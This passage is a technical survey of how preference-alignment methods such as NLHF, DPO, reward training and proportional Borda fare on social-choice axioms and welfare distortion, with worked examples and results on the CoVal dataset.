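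Violations just below the bounds need an unusual starting model. In the proof for rankings, nearly everyone ranks the responses in the order x, y, z, so there is no cycle. The starting model favours z so strongly that x and z each end with nearly half the probability. Since x beats y and y beats z, the presence of y raises x's probability. Raising x against y lowers y's probability, and x loses more from this than it gains directly.

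In the A, B, C cycle, the violation disappears well before τ reaches 3/8. If the three responses start equally likely, raising P(A ≻ B) from 0.9 to 1 changes A's probability as follows:

| τ | A's probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 28.1% | 27.9% |
| 0.125 | 30.5% | 30.7% |

DPO is monotonic for every β. Its policy is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where ρ is the starting distribution and r is the Bradley–Terry fit. An extra win for x raises x's fitted score relative to every other response. Since ρ and β don't change, x's probability cannot fall.

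### How a new supporter can hurt a response

DPO does worse when new voters join. A new voter who ranks a response first can make DPO less likely to produce it, which violates positive involvement, and one who ranks it last can make DPO more likely to produce it, which violates negative involvement.

Three voters rank the responses a, c, b; c, a, b; and c, b, a. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a's strength, exp(r(a)), is about 3.14 times b's. When a fourth voter ranks them a, b, c, the ratio falls to exactly 3, although this voter prefers a to b. This happens because a win over a stronger opponent counts for more in the fit, and the new ballot gives b its first win over c, the strongest of the three. The fall in a's relative score lowers its probability if the starting model almost never produces c. With β = 0.1 and a starting model in which b is 59,049 times as likely as a, the fourth ballot lowers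 a's probability from 61% to 50%. Reversing every ranking gives a violation of negative involvement. Standard RLHF has the same solution as DPO when scores are unrestricted, so it has the same fault.

Proportional Borda, the rule that multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of the number of comparisons it won, passes both tests. With m responses, a new voter who ranks x first adds m − 1 wins for x and at most m − 2 for any other response. Holliday and colleagues propose Borda-IPO, a variant of IPO that trains a model to follow this rule after one pass through the data to count wins.

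This result does not quite hold for ordinary IPO, because IPO divides the wins by the number of voters. If two voters rank the responses a, c, b and a third joins with a, b, c, the average gap between a and b falls from 2 places to 5/3. If the starting model almost never produces c, IPO then makes a less likely. Borda-IPO avoids this because each new voter adds to the total push away from the starting model. However, copying the whole electorate then makes the policy more extreme, so Borda-IPO loses population consistency.

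NLHF violates both involvement axioms for every τ. In the proof for positive involvement, two voters rank four responses a, c, b, d, and a third joins with a, d, b, c. If all four start equally likely, the odds of a against the other three combined are

exp(1/(2τ)) / N,

where N is the effective number of other responses (the exponential of their entropy). It is 3 if they are equally likely and close to 1 if one dominates. The new voter disagrees with the others about b, c and d, which makes those three more equal and raises N. With τ = 0.5, a falls from 48.5% to 47.6%, although all three voters rank it first.

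### Why the order of training stages matters

Developers often train a model in several stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. A method is commutative if running two stages in either order gives the same policy. Holliday and colleagues take this axiom from Bayesian epistemology, where learning two facts in either order leads to the same beliefs.

DPO and proportional Borda are commutative because each stage multiplies the starting probabilities by factors that depend only on that stage's preferences. The result still depends on the number of stages. Suppose two groups each prefer a response by 60% to 40%, the starting model gives it a probability of 10%, and β = 0.5. Training on the pooled groups raises that probability to 20%, while training on one group and then the other raises it to 36%.

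In NLHF, the factors depend on win rates against the final policy, which depends on the starting model. The proof that NLHF is not commutative uses an even cycle and one extra voter. Ana, Bob and Carla supply such a cycle, and the extra voter can share Ana's ranking of red, blue, green. With τ = 0.25 and colours that start equally likely, the results are:

| Order of training | Red | Blue | Green |
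|---|---|---|---|
| The trio, then the extra voter | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| The extra voter, then the trio | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The trio's preferences change nothing when they come first, because every colour ties with an even mixture. When they come second, the policy already mostly answers red, and green gains because a majority prefers it to red.

### Violations in real preference data

Holliday and colleagues then looked for these failures in the 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal. They took starting distributions from three open base models (Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3) by computing how likely each model was to write each of the four responses in full.

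These starting distributions were so uneven that preferences often had no visible effect. With τ = 0.01, NLHF moved at least one percentage point of probability in only 215 cases for Qwen2.5, 221 for Qwen3 and 279 for Mistral Nemo, or 15% to 20% of all cases. In some of the other cases, the starting model presumably already favoured the group's choice. DPO with β = 0.1 moved at least that much in 154, 167 and 199 of the 1,320 cases it covers, for the same models in that order.

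For the monotonicity and involvement tests, Holliday and colleagues counted a case as sensitive if one voter could change some response's probability by at least a percentage point. For monotonicity the voter changes a ranking, and for involvement the voter leaves. The table shows how many sensitive cases contained a violation of at least that size, with τ = 0.01 for NLHF and β = 0.1 for DPO:

| Violation | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
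|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| NLHF, involvement | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| DPO, involvement | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

These violations occur in at most 1.7% of all cases. Holliday and colleagues prefer the conditional figures, because the overall rate may be low only because one voter seldom affects the outcome. That is a fair reason when judging the rule, but the overall rate better indicates how many prompts are affected. A single violation typically shifted 5 to 10 percentage points of probability.

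Some violations were much larger. With Mistral Nemo as the starting model, adding a voter who ranked a response first cut its probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. With Qwen2.5, adding a voter who ranked a response last raised its probability from 7% to 99.9%. NLHF's monotonicity failures were milder. In one case, moving a response up in one ranking lowered its probability from 59% to 45%. When all responses started equally likely, DPO's violations were negligible, but NLHF could still fail. In one such case with four responses, a similar move lowered a response's probability from 73% to 53%.

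Commutativity failures were far more common. With τ = 0.01, in at least 18% to 21% of all cases the voters could be divided into two stages whose order mattered, and the median difference was at least 35 percentage points. In one case with Mistral Nemo, one order gave nearly all the probability to one response and the reverse order gave it to another. These figures are for the most damaging division the search found for each group, so a random division would have smaller effects.

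The same failures appear in actual trained models. Holliday and colleagues trained a separate small adapter (a set of extra weights) for each case where theory predicted a visible change. DPO matched the formula closely and reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted involvement violations. The match was worse when they trained one adapter on 154 cases together, because training on one prompt affected the others.

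Nash-MD matched its theory less well. Sometimes the formula gave nearly all the probability to a strongly supported response that started near zero, but training shifted the probability to another response that had started higher. Changing the training settings did not fix this, probably because Nash-MD learns from responses it samples, and it almost never samples one that starts near zero. The order of stages still made a large difference in at least a third of the cases where theory predicted one. Holliday and colleagues conclude that NLHF's theoretical virtues are a doubtful argument for Nash-MD in practice.

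### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A small τ lets a majority winner overcome a low starting probability, but a large τ is needed to prevent extra support for a response from lowering its probability, and no value of τ achieves both. At τ = 1/8, the lowest value that guarantees monotonicity for people with rankings, the probability of the response that 60% of people prefer rises only from 10% to 20%. Even a unanimous favourite that starts at one in a million stays below 0.01%.

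The conflict is less sharp in the data than in the theorem. On CoVal, Holliday and colleagues found no monotonicity violations of one percentage point or more at τ = 0.05 or above. But at τ = 0.05, a 60% winner that starts at 10% reaches only 45%, and the number of cases in which one voter matters is 40% to 48% lower than at τ = 0.01. Part of the improvement in monotonicity therefore comes from giving every voter less influence.

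Developers can also avoid a permanent pull by moving the reference policy, as COMAL does. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies this choice for several models that train on different people's preferences while observing one another. The models generally end with different policies if each keeps its own fixed reference. If the references instead follow the models' current policies, the models' combined policy, averaged over rounds, is close to a maximal lottery for the pooled preferences. The pooling gives more weight to models that receive more attention or use a weaker penalty. Moving the reference does not restore monotonicity, because maximal lotteries are not monotonic.

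For a developer who chose NLHF to respect majorities, a small τ is better. Monotonicity failures affected at most about 2% of CoVal cases at any setting, while a large τ would let the starting model outweigh clear majorities on many prompts. The order of training stages is a more practical concern, because its effects are larger and developers can often avoid them by training on all the preferences at once. A developer who considers monotonicity essential has a reason to prefer DPO or proportional Borda, which remain monotonic at every penalty strength, but neither reliably selects the Condorcet winner even when the penalty is very weak. Holliday and colleagues do not think the violations rule out NLHF, but they object to treating the axioms that single out maximal lotteries as decisive, since those axioms are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity.

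## How much welfare each method can lose

Monotonicity, Condorcet consistency and the other axioms depend on which responses people prefer, not how strongly. A response that 51% of people slightly prefer is the Condorcet winner even if it is useless to the other 49%. One can instead judge a method by the average utility of its responses, where utility is how much a response is worth to a person on a scale from 0 to 1.

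### The same comparisons, different welfare

Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities u and prefers y to y' with probability σ(η · [u(y) − u(y')]). The sharpness η, which has nothing to do with the step size η used earlier for self-play, sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. With η = log 99, or about 4.6, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. Consider this population:

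| Share of people | Value of y | Value of y' | How often they choose y |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Five sixths | 0 | 0.086 | 40.2% |

Overall, people choose y exactly half the time, although its average utility is 0.167 and that of y' is 0.072. If we swap the two responses, y' is better and people still choose y half the time. Pooled comparisons are the same for both populations, so no method that relies on them can always find the better response. With a minority of 16% instead of one sixth, y' becomes the Condorcet winner, but y still has more than twice the average utility of y'.

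This happens because the logistic curve flattens out as utility gaps grow. The minority's utility gap is nearly 12 times the majority's, but the minority's choices are only five times as far from an even split. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever choice probabilities are not a linear function of utility differences.

### Distortion and its bounds

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the resulting loss. A method's distortion is

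(highest average utility of any policy) / (average utility of the method's policy),

in the worst case over all populations, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Without a KL penalty, NLHF has a distortion of exactly

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For reward training, the paper proves an upper bound of D(η)² and a lower bound that approaches η as η grows.

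| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | NLHF | Reward training, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

No rule can improve on NLHF's figure if each annotator makes only one comparison. The example above shows this if we add many more responses with the same values as y'. Every pair still splits evenly, so a rule can only guess which response is y. With 100 responses, a random guess has an average utility of 0.073, and y's is 2.28 times as high. The ratio approaches 2.34 as the number of responses grows and the majority's utilities shrink. If annotators make several comparisons each, the same bound holds for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other by majority) a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Both reward training and NLHF meet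 this condition.

People's inconsistent choices help limit the welfare loss because they give some information about how much people care. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule would have infinite distortion.

### Why reward training can lose more

The upper bounds rest on one inequality. Write U(y) for the average utility of y, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and η. The slope is steepest at zero, where it is 1/4. For any two responses,

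P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 ≤ η · [U(y)/4 − ℓ · U(y')].

The same inequality holds for policies. An NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(η) times NLHF's.

Reward training ranks responses by Borda score, which doesn't require a direct comparison between the winner and the best response. The proof therefore compares each of them with the average response. Each comparison can lose a factor of D(η), so together they can lose a factor of D(η)².

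For example, let η = log 99, and suppose people compare 40 responses equally often: A, B and 38 versions of C that everyone values equally.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 83% | 0 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.13 | 0.046 | 0.10 |

B beats each version of C 50.3% of the time, each version of C beats A 50.2% of the time, and A beats B 52.6% of the time. Nearly all of B's comparisons are with versions of C, so B has the highest Borda score. Reward training without a penalty therefore always outputs B, although A's average utility is 2.8 times as high. The maximal lottery puts 10% on A, 6% on B and 84% on the versions of C together, for an average utility of 0.10. A's average utility is only 1.3 times that. As η grows, reward training's loss on populations of this kind can get close to a factor of η.

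### KL limits and the choice of pairs

The gap widens when the policy must stay near the reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence and compares each method with the best policy within that limit. NLHF keeps the same bound because the proof above works for any closed, convex set of allowed policies, but reward training's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

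The paper's construction uses three responses, D, E and F. In an example with η = log 99, 96% of people value F at 1, D at 0.22 and E at 0, while the other 4% value only E, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve F, which loses to E 4.9% of the time and to D 4.6% of the time. E therefore gets a slightly higher reward than D, although D's average value is five times E's. If the reference policy gives D and E equally often, and F so rarely that no allowed policy can give it much probability, reward training moves almost all the probability to E. In a similar example with η = 10, reward training reduces welfare by a factor of more than 600.

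Such examples require comparison data that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Oko and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with clipped rewards and, in a representative range of penalty strengths, find a distortion of about η · B, ignoring constants and logarithms. B is an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's frequency in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order η, as it is for NLHF. A developer who keeps reward training therefore has good reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses.

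The way developers pair responses matters too. The results for reward training above assume that they draw the two responses in a pair independently. Otherwise, reward training's distortion can be unbounded for any η. For example, suppose W is worth 1 to everyone, X is worth 0.5 to everyone, Y is worth 1 to half the people and 0 to the rest, and Z is worthless to everyone. With η = log 99, if nearly all comparisons are between W and X, W and Y, or Y and Z, the fitted rewards follow these three shares:

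- W beats X with 91%, so X scores 2.30 below W.
- W beats Y with 74.5%, and Y beats Z with 74.5%, so Z scores 2 × 1.07 = 2.14 below W.

The worthless Z therefore scores above X. If the KL limit leaves a choice only between X and Z, reward training picks Z. NLHF avoids this because it directly uses the share of comparisons X wins against Z, which is 91%. Leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model face a similar risk when they show some models more often than others, as Chatbot Arena does with new and highly ranked models.

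When NLHF uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, its guarantee holds only relative to policies that are no further from the reference policy than its own. A very strong penalty keeps NLHF's policy close to the reference policy, so the guarantee is then little evidence of how good the responses are.

### How much weight the bounds can bear

These are worst-case bounds, and the populations that reach them are contrived. The bounds do not show that NLHF gives higher average utility than reward training on ordinary prompts. When people are fairly inconsistent, as with η = 1, NLHF's worst-case loss is mild. Reward training's is also mild, but only if there is no KL limit and developers draw the two responses in each pair independently.

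The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with A, B and C would leave every choice unchanged, but A would be 1.15 times as good as B instead of 2.8 times. Restricting utilities to between 0 and 1 rules out this shift because it would push some values above 1. The restriction still allows adding 0.5 to the utilities of the 83% alone, which also leaves every choice unchanged and lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

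A shared η is a stronger assumption, because it equates consistency with strength of feeling. Someone who always notices a spelling mistake will consistently prefer the correct version, so the model would assign them a strong preference even if the mistake hardly matters to them.

Average utility is only one standard. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first. In the example above, A has the highest average utility but is worth nothing to 83% of people, and B is worth a little to all of them. Someone who wants most users to get something could reasonably choose B. Proportional methods have other aims, so low distortion is not a reason to prefer or reject them.

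### Repeating the same comparison

Developers can reduce the loss by collecting more information from each annotator. In the example with y and y', asking everyone the same question twice does not help. If the two answers are independent, 29.8% of people choose y both times and 29.8% choose y' both times, so swapping the responses changes neither figure. Asking a third time helps, because 21.6% choose y all three times and only 17.8% choose y' every time.

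Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions are enough. To rank options correctly when their average utilities differ by at least ε, the number must grow in proportion to log(1/ε), and no method can do with fewer. Let p be the probability that a given person chooses y. That person's utility difference is log(p/(1 − p))/η, and

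log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k,

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chance that y wins k comparisons in a row is pᵏ, so d repetitions are enough to estimate the first d terms, and the rest shrink exponentially as d grows. (For k = 2, the bracket is again 2p − 1, which is why the second answer added nothing.)

The number of repetitions needed also depends on the estimation method. Fitting each person's utilities by maximum likelihood within the allowed range, then averaging them, can require about 1/ε² repetitions. The range cuts off estimates that are too high but not those that are too low, which biases the average. A better method randomly chooses how many repetitions to use for each person. In simulations with five options, it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person on average as the smallest difference fell from 0.06 to 0.002.

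Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it, in which case the extra answers add no information. Repeated answers are also scarce in existing data. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

### Two different comparisons per annotator

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer answers because it makes stronger assumptions. It uses the linear model from earlier, in which utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and gives everyone's list of weights θ a length of 1. It also assumes that people always choose the response they value more, and that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired direction in feature space.

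One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. If developers choose the directions uniformly at random, the average arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one points the same way as the population's average θ. This is consistent with the earlier example with y and y' because fixing the length of θ gives everyone the same overall strength of preference, which supplies the information that pooled comparisons lack.

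One comparison per person cannot reveal how unequally a response benefits people, because two opposed camps can produce the same even splits as a population without camps. With two comparisons per person, each person's answers are more strongly correlated if there are opposed camps. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons are enough to identify the whole distribution of θ, as is one comparison if people also report whether their preference is strong. A developer could then maximise, for example, average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation.

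The two answers must be linked to the same person, who can stay anonymous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, without annotator information, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably recover the variance of reward differences across people.

### Choosing the best of three

Asking people for the best of three responses reveals which responses appeal to the same people. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population. It proves that best-of-three choices can identify the correlations between utilities, but the shares of people preferring each response in a pair cannot. For example, if three responses have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations. If the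 utilities are independent and equally variable, each response is best for a third of people. If nearly everyone values the first two almost equally, the third is best for about half.

This helps with personalisation, since one choice then helps predict another, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report improvements on several real datasets. It helps less with average welfare because, when utilities are normally distributed, a majority always prefers the response with the higher average, so pairwise comparisons already rank the responses correctly.

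### Measuring response times

Response times could reveal how strong people's preferences are without asking them more questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's leaning between two options moves at random, with a steady drift v equal to the utility difference, until it reaches b or −b and the person chooses. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 2b, but people with strong preferences decide faster. In the example with y and y', the minority would take less than half as long as the majority on average.

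Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted average of the choices (+1 for y, −1 for y') equals the average utility difference. They also estimate b from the response times. With one anonymous choice per person and enough data, the method finds the best response, so its distortion is 1. The lower bound for one comparison per person does not apply because it assumes that developers see only the choices.

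Echenique and colleagues tested their estimate of average preferences on real data, in which 98 people made nearly 13,800 choices in total between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimate with a target computed from each participant's own choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices and their response times, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 (1 means the same direction), while the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the ordinary fit was already close.

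The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so b is the same for all annotators. If caution varied, a careful annotator with strong preferences could look like a quick one with weak preferences. Comparing two long answers also takes reading time, which would have to be separated from decision time. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, so the method has not been tested on them.
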